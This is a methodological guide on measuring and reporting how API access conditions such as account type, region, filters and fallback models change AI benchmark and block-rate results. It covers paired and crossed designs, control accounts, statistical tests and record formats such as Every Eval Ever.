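Suppose an evaluator had tested Gemini 3 Flash at low effort on October 24, when it got 71% right, and at high effort on November 26, when it got 92% right. High effort would have appeared to add 21 points, three times its advantage over low effort on November 26.

Some of this variation is probably chance. Each figure comes from only 26 to 104 pairs, and Gemini's largest and smallest gaps are roughly two standard errors apart, which is unsurprising when comparing the extremes of several results. SWAP also stops as soon as there is enough evidence, so short runs tend to overstate the gap. But testing A and B simultaneously costs no more than testing them in separate weeks, so an evaluator has little reason to risk testing them separately.

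*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that endpoints change without notice. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the researchers reported a change only if the difference between two neighbouring sets of 24 samples was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the resulting rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, a two-week test of one endpoint would have about a 3% chance of being affected by a change.

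A second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found a higher rate, with lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. One of these changes matches an entry in the provider Together AI's public changelog announcing that requests for an old Mistral model would go to a different one. Both methods look for changes in the model's output, so either could miss a change to a moderation layer that the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger.

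The evidence that scores depend on the time of day is weaker. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attribute about 20% of the variation in the average scores to daily and weekly cycles. But single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 by chance. The published figures imply that the averages varied by about that much, so cycles can explain little of the variation. The analysis also checked nearly 90 cycle lengths, each with a one in 20 chance of looking significant in random data. The researchers found six significant cycles, when they could expect about four by chance.

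*Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated one task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. Replies were faster at the weekend, but the average results were fairly stable.

### Control accounts

Researchers faced similar problems when they audited search engines. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) examined how much Google and Bing tailored results to the person searching. Two people could also get different results because the index had just changed, their searches went to different data centres, or the company was testing a new design on some users.

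Each of their experiments therefore included a control account, set up exactly like one of the test accounts. To test the effect of gender, for example, they created one male account, two female accounts and one marked "other". All four sent the same searches at the same moment. Any difference between the two female accounts was noise, and a difference between the male and female accounts counted as an effect of gender only if it was larger than that noise.

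An evaluator can compare two accounts under access condition A with one under condition B, or preferably two under each. Repeat runs from one account show how much the answers vary. A second account under the same condition serves as a control and also shows whether the provider treats supposedly identical accounts differently, for example because it is testing a new filter on some customers.

Hannák and colleagues also found that one search could affect the next. If someone searched Google for "test" and then "touring" within ten minutes, about three of the ten results for "touring" changed, and some were about Turing tests. The researchers waited 11 minutes between searches to avoid this. In an AI test, starting a new conversation for each prompt removes the most obvious way one prompt could affect the next. But no waiting time is known to clear an account's history, so the order has to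 be random.

Accounts that run at the same time can also affect one another. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) compared a browser collecting Google ads alone with one running alongside seven others. The browser running alone received a wider range of ads in all four repetitions, for example 37 different ads compared with 25. In an AI test, accounts in the same organisation may share a rate limit or a warning, so A and B should be in separate organisations if possible.

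### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator sends 400 prompts under both conditions and counts the blocks:

| | B blocked it | B let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked it | 46 | 14 | 60 |
| A let it through | 38 | 302 | 340 |
| Total | 84 | 316 | 400 |

B blocked 24 more prompts than A, a difference of 6 percentage points. This difference comes entirely from the 52 prompts on which the conditions disagreed, of which A alone blocked 14 and B alone blocked 38.

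If the access condition had no effect, each of those 52 prompts would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split of about 26 to 26 would be typical. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. If *b* is the number of prompts blocked only under A and *c* the number blocked only under B, the statistic is

(*c* − *b*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 24² / 52 = 11.1.

If access had no effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 and reach 11.1 about one time in a thousand.

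The standard error of the difference, with *n* prompts, is

√(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(52 − 1.44) / 400,

or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 6, from about 2.5 to 9.5 points. If the evaluator had sent one set of 400 prompts under A and a different set under B, and had got the same totals, the interval would have been 0.7 to 11.3. Pairing makes it narrower because some prompts are much more likely to be blocked than others, and both conditions now get the same ones.

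Many of the 52 disagreements between A and B would probably have occurred even if the access conditions had been identical. When the evaluator ran A again under the same conditions, 34 prompts got a different result, with 18 changing in one direction and 16 in the other.

Subtracting 34 from 52 does not give the number of real effects either. Suppose a prompt has a 30% chance of being blocked under A and a 60% chance under B. Two runs of A will disagree 42% of the time, and a run of A and a run of B will disagree 54% of the time. B raises the chance of a block by 30 points but the chance of a disagreement by only 12. The excess of 18 disagreements in the example is therefore compatible with a net rise of 24 blocks.

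The evaluator can conclude that B blocked more prompts on average, but cannot tell which prompts it affected. To find out, the evaluator could send each of the 52 prompts another ten times under each condition. The original results should not count towards the second test, since the evaluator chose those prompts because their results differed between conditions.

The repeat run is also a check on whether a whole run can shift without any change in access. The two runs of A differed by a net two prompts, or half a point, with an interval of about 3 points on either side. This shows no sign of a general shift, but a single repeat could miss one, so a test that supports an important decision should include several.

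The amount of ordinary variation depends on the prompts, so evaluators cannot use a figure from another test. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times each at several temperatures, and had a language model label the responses as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of these changes were labeling errors, including at least 9 of one model's 81 changes at temperature 0. Across all settings, one model gave unstable responses to 89% of the copyright requests but to none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen measured refusals by models without an outside filter, so the figures for blocks by such a filter could be quite different.

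### Why many prompts do not replace many accounts

The interval of 2.5 to 9.5 points applies only to the two accounts in the test. A company that owns both accounts can use it to choose between them, but it doesn't show that new accounts in general get more blocks than old ones, because accounts of the same type may differ for reasons the evaluator can't see.

Suppose that the block rates of accounts of one type have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With *m* accounts of each type, this variation alone gives the difference between the types a standard error of

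√(4²/*m* + 4²/*m*).

The error due to the accounts is 5.7 points with one account of each type and 2.0 points with eight of each. Adding prompts doesn't reduce it. With one account of each type, using 4,000 prompts instead of 400 would reduce the error due to the prompts from 1.8 points to about 0.6, but the total error would still be 5.7 points.

The evaluator can get a much better estimate for the same number of requests by dividing the prompts among more accounts. With eight accounts of each type, the first A account and the first B account would both get the same 50 prompts, the second pair would get another 50, and so on:

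| Accounts of each type | Prompts per account | Error from accounts | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 200 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 50 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

With one account of each type, a measured difference of 6 points is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −6 to 18. With eight of each, the range is roughly 1 to 11. These ranges treat the standard deviation of 4 as known, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the accounts in the test, which makes them a little wider.

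Statisticians call the thing that receives a treatment the experimental unit. In a test of account types, the unit is the account, so 400 prompts from one account are 400 measurements of a single unit. This distinction mattered when Tschantz and colleagues recorded the ads that two browsers received over 200 page loads. Each browser got certain ads for a while and then switched to others, so neighbouring page loads were far from independent.

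The recommended permutation test is simple to apply to accounts. The evaluator calculates the block rate for each account and the difference between the averages for the two account types. A computer then reassigns the labels "A" and "B" in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. With eight accounts of each type, there are 12,870 ways to assign the labels. With four, there are 70, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2 in 70, or about 3%. With three, there are 20 and the lowest possible p-value is 10%, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, however many prompts each account sends.

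The permutation test is most convincing if the evaluator assigns accounts to treatments at random. To study identity verification, for example, the evaluator could start with 16 similar unverified accounts and draw lots to choose the eight that will be verified. If the account holders decided for themselves, the verified accounts might also be older, or belong to people who do more security work. The evaluator would need the provider's permission for so many accounts, or the help of colleagues who already have them.

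The same reasoning applies to other conditions. A test that uses one server in Brazil and one in India has only one example of each request origin, and a test run on one day before a policy change and one day after it has only one example of each period.

### Crossed designs and conditions that cannot be separated

If an evaluator changes one condition at a time, an effect that needs two conditions together will not show up. Suppose a provider applies a stricter filter only to new accounts in one region:

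| Blocked | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old account | 15% | 15% |
| New account | 15% | 21% |

If an increase occurs only with a new account in region 2, an evaluator who starts with an old account in region 1 will see no difference after changing only the account or only the region. A fully crossed test detects the increase because it sends every prompt under all four combinations of account and region.

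An estimate of how two conditions interact is less precise than an estimate of either effect alone. If a new account has an effect of 6 points in region 2 and 0 points in region 1, each with an independent standard error of 1.8 points, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Testing every combination also takes many more runs. Five conditions with two options each make 32 combinations, whereas changing them one at a time from a fixed starting point takes only six. It is usually best to test every combination of the two or three conditions most likely to interact and hold the rest constant.

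Some conditions always change together. For example, Alibaba Cloud's Beijing and Singapore services use different API keys, so comparing the services also means comparing the keys. An evaluator also cannot compare individual and organisation accounts under Anthropic's higher cybersecurity tiers, because individuals cannot get those tiers. Using more prompts or a more sophisticated statistical model does not help in either case. The evaluator can report only the combined effect, for example "the effect of moving from the Beijing service to the Singapore service, including the change of key".

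Sometimes another comparison can separate the conditions. An organisation in OpenAI's Daybreak programme may be able to send the same prompt from one account with and without the relaxed filters, which would separate the effect of the permission from the effects of the account's plan and history. In other cases the evaluator can limit the comparison to what is available under every condition, such as the models that answered from every location in the study of moderation across countries.

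### Multiple comparisons

An evaluator who finds no overall difference may then check each subject, region and account type separately. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, each result needs a probability below 0.25%. The worked example, at about 0.09%, would pass, but not if it were the most striking of 100 comparisons, where the threshold would be 0.05%. The count has to include every comparison the evaluator made, published or not.

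The correction also makes it harder to detect a difference on any single prompt in a follow-up. If the evaluator resends the 52 disputed prompts ten times under each condition, one prompt might be blocked once under A and nine times under B. A standard test for small samples gives a p-value of about 0.11%, but the corrected threshold for 52 prompts is just under 0.10%, so even this large difference would narrowly miss significance.

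It is better to name one main comparison in advance and treat any others as ideas for a new test with new prompts. Substitution audits can also make their choices in advance. For example, Zhang and colleagues fix the number of queries and the decision threshold for IRIS before they query the suspect endpoint.

### A smaller design

Most requests in the worked example provided no information about the access effect, because 302 prompts got through under both conditions and 46 got through under neither. An evaluator on a small budget can concentrate on borderline prompts, which the service sometimes blocks and sometimes lets through.

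Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use the same idea to detect changes in a model. They look for short inputs for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that the model's answer varies even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the weights often breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time. Each check needed only five such inputs, sent three times each. Hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year. An evaluator could run this check before, during and after a test to see whether the model changed, though the researchers found suitable inputs for only about three-quarters of endpoints.

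To look for a difference in blocking, the evaluator could first run more than 100 prompts a few times under A and keep 100 that were blocked in some runs but not others. Sending these under A, under B and under A again takes 300 requests, plus a few harmless controls. If A and B disagree on about 30 of the 100, the test will usually detect a difference of 15 points or more. That difference applies only to borderline prompts and will probably be larger than the difference on an ordinary benchmark, so the evaluator should not report it as the effect on the benchmark score.

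Another way to save money is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary test after every few prompts and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. SWAP avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets part of it on each pair, for example that B will be the stricter condition. The stake grows if the bet is right, shrinks if it is wrong, and stays the same if A and B agree. After *d* disagreements, of which *s* went the predicted way, the stake is

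*E* = ∫₀¹ (1 + *f*)ˢ (1 − *f*)ᵈ⁻ˢ d*f*,

where *f* is the fraction of the stake that the evaluator bets each time. The integral averages over all possible fractions, because the best one depends on the unknown size of the effect.

If there is no access effect, the game is fair, and the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every pair and stop once it reaches 20. If either condition could be the stricter one, the evaluator puts half the stake on each. Eight disagreements in a row in the same direction would then be enough to reach 20.

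The number of prompts saved by stopping early depends on the size of the effect. In the worked example, if the disagreements came at a steady rate, the stake would pass 20 only after about 350 of the 400 prompts. A larger effect would end the test much sooner, but the difference measured at that point would tend to be too high.

### What a null result permits

If the interval for a difference includes zero, the evaluator has not shown that the access condition has no effect. A difference of 1 point with an interval from −4 to 6 is compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the one in the worked example.

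The evaluator can make a stronger claim if the whole interval lies within limits chosen in advance. Suppose a difference of less than 3 points in either direction would not matter. With 400 prompts and 34 disagreements, as in the repeat run, the interval extends about 2.9 points on either side of the result, so it would fit within the limits only if the measured difference were almost exactly zero. With about 1,000 prompts, the interval would have an 80% chance of fitting if there were no effect. If it did fit, the evaluator could report that any difference between these two accounts, on this kind of prompt and on these dates, was probably smaller than 3 points. Making the same claim about two types of account would require testing many accounts.

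A null result also means little if the prompts could not have revealed a difference. Zhang and colleagues tried to audit 27 models with SWAP, and for 6 of them they found no set of puzzles on which high effort did reliably better than low effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave equally good answers in 29 of 30 pairs. If a reseller had switched the effort for one of these models, the test would not have detected it. An evaluator can check for this problem by adding a condition known to change the result, such as the same account with an adjustable filter turned up. If the test misses that change, it could easily have missed an access effect too.

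Results from new accounts may not apply to accounts that people have used for years. Hannák and colleagues created new accounts that differed in age, gender, search history and other features, and found that only being logged in and the internet address measurably changed the search results. But the results of 200 real Google users differed from a new account's more often than two new accounts' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points. Much of this difference was related to location. Google showed some users shops near other places, even though the researchers sent every search through the same internet address.

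## Reporting access conditions beside the score

An evaluator who tests for access effects learns about the service behind a score, but readers benefit only if the evaluator publishes that information with the score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected about 230,000 results from leaderboards, papers and harness logs in one format. The inference platform, the service that ran the model, is missing or marked "unknown" in 98% of the rows.

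### What published results leave out

AlphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, heavily influences that figure because it supplied about 71% of the results. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the database's 31 formats equal weight, on average 27% of rows included the platform's name, 23% included the temperature and 23% included the token limit. All rows included the model's name.

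A blank field may mean that the evaluator didn't report the provider, or that the import software missed a provider named in a footnote. Someone using only the database can't tell which. Only about 2,400 rows list a platform, and over a third of those list Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Fewer than one row in a hundred lists a hosted service.

Batzner and colleagues reran published tests of three open models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results, question by question, with the official records from HELM, a widely used harness. On one reasoning test, the official records for the model Pythia contained only empty replies, all scored as zero. The researchers' own run produced text and scored low, but above zero. They attribute the empty replies to the way the model was served, and warn that without serving details, such a comparison can reveal a discrepancy but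 not always its cause.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, took test results from the same database and built a tool that flags missing information. Of about 102,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that another evaluator would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had reported matching results, the outside evaluators provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none.

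The live version of the tool now gives a lower figure of 78% for results that leave at least one item undisclosed, most often the output length, according to *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* by EvalEval, the research coalition behind both projects. The collection has grown since the paper, and the rule for which items apply may also have changed, so the drop does not show that evaluators have become more open.

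Neither percentage measures missing access data. The paper's check relies mainly on the temperature, a related sampling setting, the token limit, the prompt template and whether the model used reasoning, so a result can pass even if no provider is listed. If the check also required the platform, the share of incomplete results could rise but not fall.

Most scores also can't be checked against another party's result. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Access conditions may explain some of these differences, but so may prompts and harnesses. For example, Batzner and colleagues cite two scores for LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because the evaluators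 used different harnesses.

### Recording access in Every Eval Ever

The Every Eval Ever format has a few fields that bear on access. Most are optional in version 0.2.2, the version that contributors were reviewing in July 2026:

| Field | Required | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `inference_platform` | No | The hosted service that ran the model |
| `inference_engine` | No | The software that ran a local copy |
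| `evaluation_timestamp` | No | When the test ran |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | Yes | When someone created the record |
| `evaluator_relationship` | Yes | Whether the developer or someone else ran the test |
| `generation_config` | No | Temperature, token limit and similar settings |
| `error`, for each question | No | Refusals, timeouts and API errors, in one text field |

A valid record can give the date someone copied a score from a website but not the date of the test. The published field reference lists no field for the region, account, credit source or number of fallbacks.

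An evaluator can't simply add these at the top level, because the format rejects unknown fields there. Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking* describes how the open-source web software project abandoned its own top-level section for this reason and put its data in `additional_details`, a free-form field. The same field can hold access conditions. In this invented example, a developer called D offers a model called Model X:

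```json
"model_info": {
  "name": "Model X",
  "id": "developer-d/model-x-2026-10-01",
  "developer": "Developer D",
  "inference_platform": "Developer D API",
  "additional_details": {
    "access_interface": "API, no gateway",
    "access_request_origin": "Germany",
    "access_processing_region": "EU endpoint, exact location unknown",
    "access_account": "organisation, paid plan, over one year old",
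    "access_permissions": "none, default filters",
    "access_credit_source": "evaluators' own money",
    "access_fallback": "on, substitute is Model W"
  }
}
```

The names that begin with `access_` are not part of the standard, so another evaluator might use `region` or `server_location` instead. Groups that share results should agree on names first, since a search for one name would miss the others. Counts of refusals, blocks, fallbacks and access failures belong with the score because they can differ between two tests of the same model.

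Recording these items in the free-form field could also help them become proper fields. Batzner and colleagues admitted a field only if at least one existing framework or published result reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing the score, and they expected others to be able to report it. Region and account type would more easily meet these criteria if evaluators were already recording them.

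Conversion can still lose some details. If the converter for lm-eval-harness, a popular open-source harness, finds no numerical result for a question, it gives the question a score of zero and marks it wrong, so an access failure could look like a wrong answer. The evaluator can prevent this by writing a fixed label, such as "block" or "access_failure", in each affected question's error field and saving the original stop reason.

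Fallbacks are harder to report because each record describes one model. EvalEval's *Review summary*, which collects contributors' comments from the July review, mentions plans to support tests that involve several models later. Until then, a record for Model X that includes Model W's answers needs a note that identifies the substitute and states how many questions it answered. One contributor proposed a mandatory field stating whether the evaluator used an API or a local copy. That would help, although "API" alone does not identify the provider.

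### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance covers the provider and the safeguards better than the account. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full logs together with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, and all relevant settings. The same international network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian government published, covers reporting in more general terms:

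| Item | Every Eval Ever 0.2.2 | NAAIMES guide | Network's post on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Optional | Yes | Not by name |
| Model settings | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on or off | No field | Yes, with the reason | Not by name |
| Uncertainty of the score | Optional | Yes | Yes, in almost every case |
| Relationship with the developer | Required | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Region of the service, account type or fallback count | No field | Not mentioned | Not by name |

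The post asks for the version tested and "any other settings that could modulate evaluation results". A careful evaluator could read that as including the region and account, but one working from a checklist will probably leave them out.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the US standards agency's January 2026 draft, which the NAAIMES guide builds on. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results. It is voluntary and meant for technical staff at AI developers, customers and outside evaluators.

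According to the NAAIMES guide, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and external validity (that test results also hold in real use). Both could depend on access conditions, for example if a developer tests a model without the filters that the public version has.

Reuel and colleagues compared 15 other reporting formats and tools, including documentation for datasets and models, and found none that combined a reporting framework, data from individual tests and descriptions of the benchmarks. Their own format combines all three, but it takes its test data from Every Eval Ever, so it can't show a region or account type that nobody entered there.

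### A minimum record and a fuller one

An evaluator could reasonably publish a short record with every score and keep a fuller one for readers who want to repeat or challenge the result:

| Subject | Minimum record | Fuller record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated name requested, and any other model that answered | Name returned for each question, and system fingerprint |
| Service | Provider, interface and any gateway | Endpoint, routing settings and advertised token limit |
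| Date | First and last day of the test | Time of each request |
| Region | Processing region, if the evaluator chose one | Request origin, and any VPN or cloud server |
| Account | Ordinary or special access, and whether filters were at their defaults | Plan, approximate age, recent safety testing and warnings |
| Credits | Who paid | Terms, and whether the provider knew who was testing |
| Outcomes | Number of answers, refusals, blocks, fallbacks and access failures | Outcome and stop reason for each question |
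| Score | Number correct, scoring rule and interval | Results under other scoring rules, and repeat runs |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, token limit, search and tools | Full prompt template, system prompt, temperature and retry rule |

The minimum record includes the items that can change a score by many points or change which model the score describes. Request origin is only in the fuller record because there is only weak evidence that it changes a model's answers. In a study of regional differences, request origin belongs in the minimum record.

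Reports should also give the number of runs beside the score. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* says that Anthropic has switched between averaging five and ten attempts when reporting one science exam, and that OpenAI went from 64 attempts per question to eight for majority-vote scores on a mathematics test. A majority vote counts only the model's most common answer, so changing the number of attempts can change the expected score as well as its precision.

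### A filled-in example

Suppose the evaluators in the earlier example give Model X a test of 500 questions. Their published record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 75.8% (379 of 500), counting every answer as served |
| 95% interval | 71.9% to 79.3% |
| Answered by Model X | 455, of which 364 correct |
| Refusals | 5 |
| Blocks | 10 |
| Fallbacks | 25, all to Model W, of which 15 correct |
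| Access failures | 5, after three retries each |
| Range for Model X alone | 72.8% to 80.8% |
| Model requested | `model-x-2026-10-01` |
| Service | Developer D's own API, EU endpoint, no gateway |
| Request origin | Germany |
| Account | Paid organisation account, over a year old, default filters, no special permissions or warnings |
| Credits | Evaluators' own money |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, 32,000-token limit, no search or tools |
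| Dates | 9 to 11 November 2026 |
| Repeat run | 75.2%, same account and settings, 12 to 14 November |

The interval estimates how the service would do on similar questions. If *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This formula, known as the Wilson interval, also gives the interval in the network's post on sharing, which is 74% to 89% for a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The formula treats the questions as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if, for instance, many of them are about the same document. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

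The range for Model X alone reflects a second kind of uncertainty, about how it would have scored on the 40 questions lost to blocks, fallbacks or access problems. The five refusals count as failures.

To estimate how Model X would do on similar questions without the filters and faults, the evaluators have to allow for both kinds of uncertainty. A cautious range goes from 68.7%, the lower limit of the interval around 72.8%, to 84.0%, the upper limit of the interval around 80.8%. This range is about twice as wide as the interval for the service, although only 8% of the answers were missing.

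A news story or chart caption has no room for 16 rows, but one sentence can give the most important facts: "Model X scored 75.8% through D's API in November 2026, with another model answering 5% of the questions."

### Naming the service in the claim

Careful records are of little use if the summary then attributes everything to the model. These invented claims show how to name the service that produced the result:

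| Overclaim | Claim that the log supports |
|---|---|
| "Model X refuses 20% of medical questions." | "In October 2026, D's API returned no answer to 100 of 500 medical questions for Model X. A filter blocked 70, and the model declined 30." |
| "Only 2% of attempts to misuse Model X succeed." | "Through D's API with default filters, 8 of 400 harmful requests to Model X got harmful help. The filter stopped 370." |
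| "Model X censors political questions in India." | "On 3 November, D's API gave evasive answers to 52 of 200 political questions sent from a server in India and 38 of the same 200 sent from a server in Brazil." |

In the first case, Model X's own refusal rate could be between 6% and 20%, and the original sentence gives the upper limit as the result. In the second, Model X gave harmful help in 8 of the 30 cases that the filter did not stop (27%), so the 2% describes only the service with its filter on.

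"Censors" also implies a purpose, which a count of evasive answers can't establish. The rewritten claim shows that the evidence comes from one server in each country on one day. Adding the result of a repeat run would help readers judge the 14-answer difference.

An evaluator who gets similar results from several providers, or from a local copy of an open model, has good grounds for a broader claim about the model. Naming the services tested still helps.

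### Burden, privacy and the risk to an account

Evaluators already have a lot to document. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists take considerable mental effort, duplicate work between teams and have not been widely adopted, so they make every field optional and extract what they can from existing sources. Batzner and colleagues require as few fields as possible, because stricter rules would exclude most existing results.

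Evaluators don't have to type most of the access record by hand, because the harness already has the model names, dates, settings and stop reasons. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for three widely used harnesses. The evaluator describes the account once and updates the description when something changes. Sorting refusals, blocks and fallbacks is more difficult, but an evaluator has to do that anyway to interpret the score.

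Making the fields mandatory would probably help less than expected, because evaluators in a hurry could enter "unknown" everywhere. About 18% of the platform entries in Every Eval Ever already contain that word. A better rule would accept "unknown" only with a short reason, such as "the gateway does not name the provider". Developers have less excuse for leaving fields blank, since they know their own settings and often their serving arrangements.

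Privacy is a more serious objection to the fuller record. A small city, an unusual account plan and an exact testing time could together identify a researcher who works alone. This could endanger someone who tests political questions from a country that punishes criticism of the government. Readers usually need only broad categories, such as "over a year old" instead of the date the account opened, or "South-East Asia" instead of a city. Evaluators should remove keys, account numbers and request IDs from published logs.

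A provider could also use a published record to find the evaluator's account. Few accounts will have sent exactly 1,482 requests to one model between 2 p.m. and 3:10 p.m. on a particular day. The provider could then close the account, watch it more closely, or relax the filters on it so that the next test produced better results. The network's post on sharing doesn't discuss this risk. Its main reasons for withholding information are that attackers could misuse the information and developers could train on the test questions.

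The access record often adds little to this risk. If the evaluator publishes the prompts, the provider can search its logs for them. An evaluator who applied for a research grant or vetted access has already told the provider which account to look for. The record adds the most risk when an independent evaluator keeps the prompts private and plans to test the same service again.

In that case, the evaluator can publish the minimum record with the score and delay the rest until the follow-up test is finished. Dates to the nearest week are usually precise enough, unless the service changed during that week. Anthropic changed one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, so a score labelled only "launch week" could refer to either version. The evaluator should always publish the provider, the scoring rule and the outcome counts with the score, because readers can't interpret it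 without them.

To show that nobody has altered the delayed record, the evaluator can publish its hash at the start. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any edit to the file produces a different code. When the full record comes out, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise the provider could discover the record's contents early by hashing likely records until one matched.

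The evaluator can also give the full record to someone it trusts. The network's post recommends sharing different amounts with the public, with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and with developers. It suggests that developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so they can fix them. A trusted body can check the details that identify an account and confirm that the public summary is accurate, while the provider should get the vulnerability report without those details.

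If an evaluator delays publishing the full record, the provider may change the model or its filters in the meantime, and nobody will then be able to repeat the test. An evaluator with no particular reason to fear being identified should therefore publish everything except personal details immediately.

### Leaderboard entries without access data

A leaderboard that deleted every entry without a named platform could lose almost all of its entries. Every Eval Ever would lose about 99% of its rows, counting those marked "unknown". Many of those scores are still useful, particularly for open models that the evaluator probably ran locally and for large differences between old and new models.

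Leaderboard maintainers should keep entries that lack access details and label them "access conditions unknown". They should not assume that the evaluator used the developer's API, even if that is the most likely route. They can ask the submitter for the missing details and add them with the date they arrived.

Ranking is the harder problem. Suppose one model scores 81% with unknown access and another scores 79% on its developer's API with no fallbacks. The first score may have come from a substitute model, a different interface or a better provider. Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 3.4 points between APIs and chat websites for the same models, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that the first model is better. The leaderboard could show the two as tied, or display the scores of entries with unknown access without ranking them.

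The leaderboard can require the minimum record for new entries. It should list results for the same model from different services separately, because an average of a good provider and a bad one doesn't accurately describe either. Every Eval Ever keeps conflicting results as separate records, so users can investigate why they differ. If a score includes answers from a substitute model, the leaderboard should name both models beside the score and give the share of questions the substitute answered.

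This information also needs to stay with the score when it is copied elsewhere. EvalEval offers a tool that posts results from Every Eval Ever to model pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The tool copies the benchmark, task, score and date, and adds a link to the full record. Readers who don't follow the link won't see which platform was used to access the model. The Hugging Face format also has a line for notes, where an evaluator could write "Developer D's API, default filters, 5% of answers from Model W".
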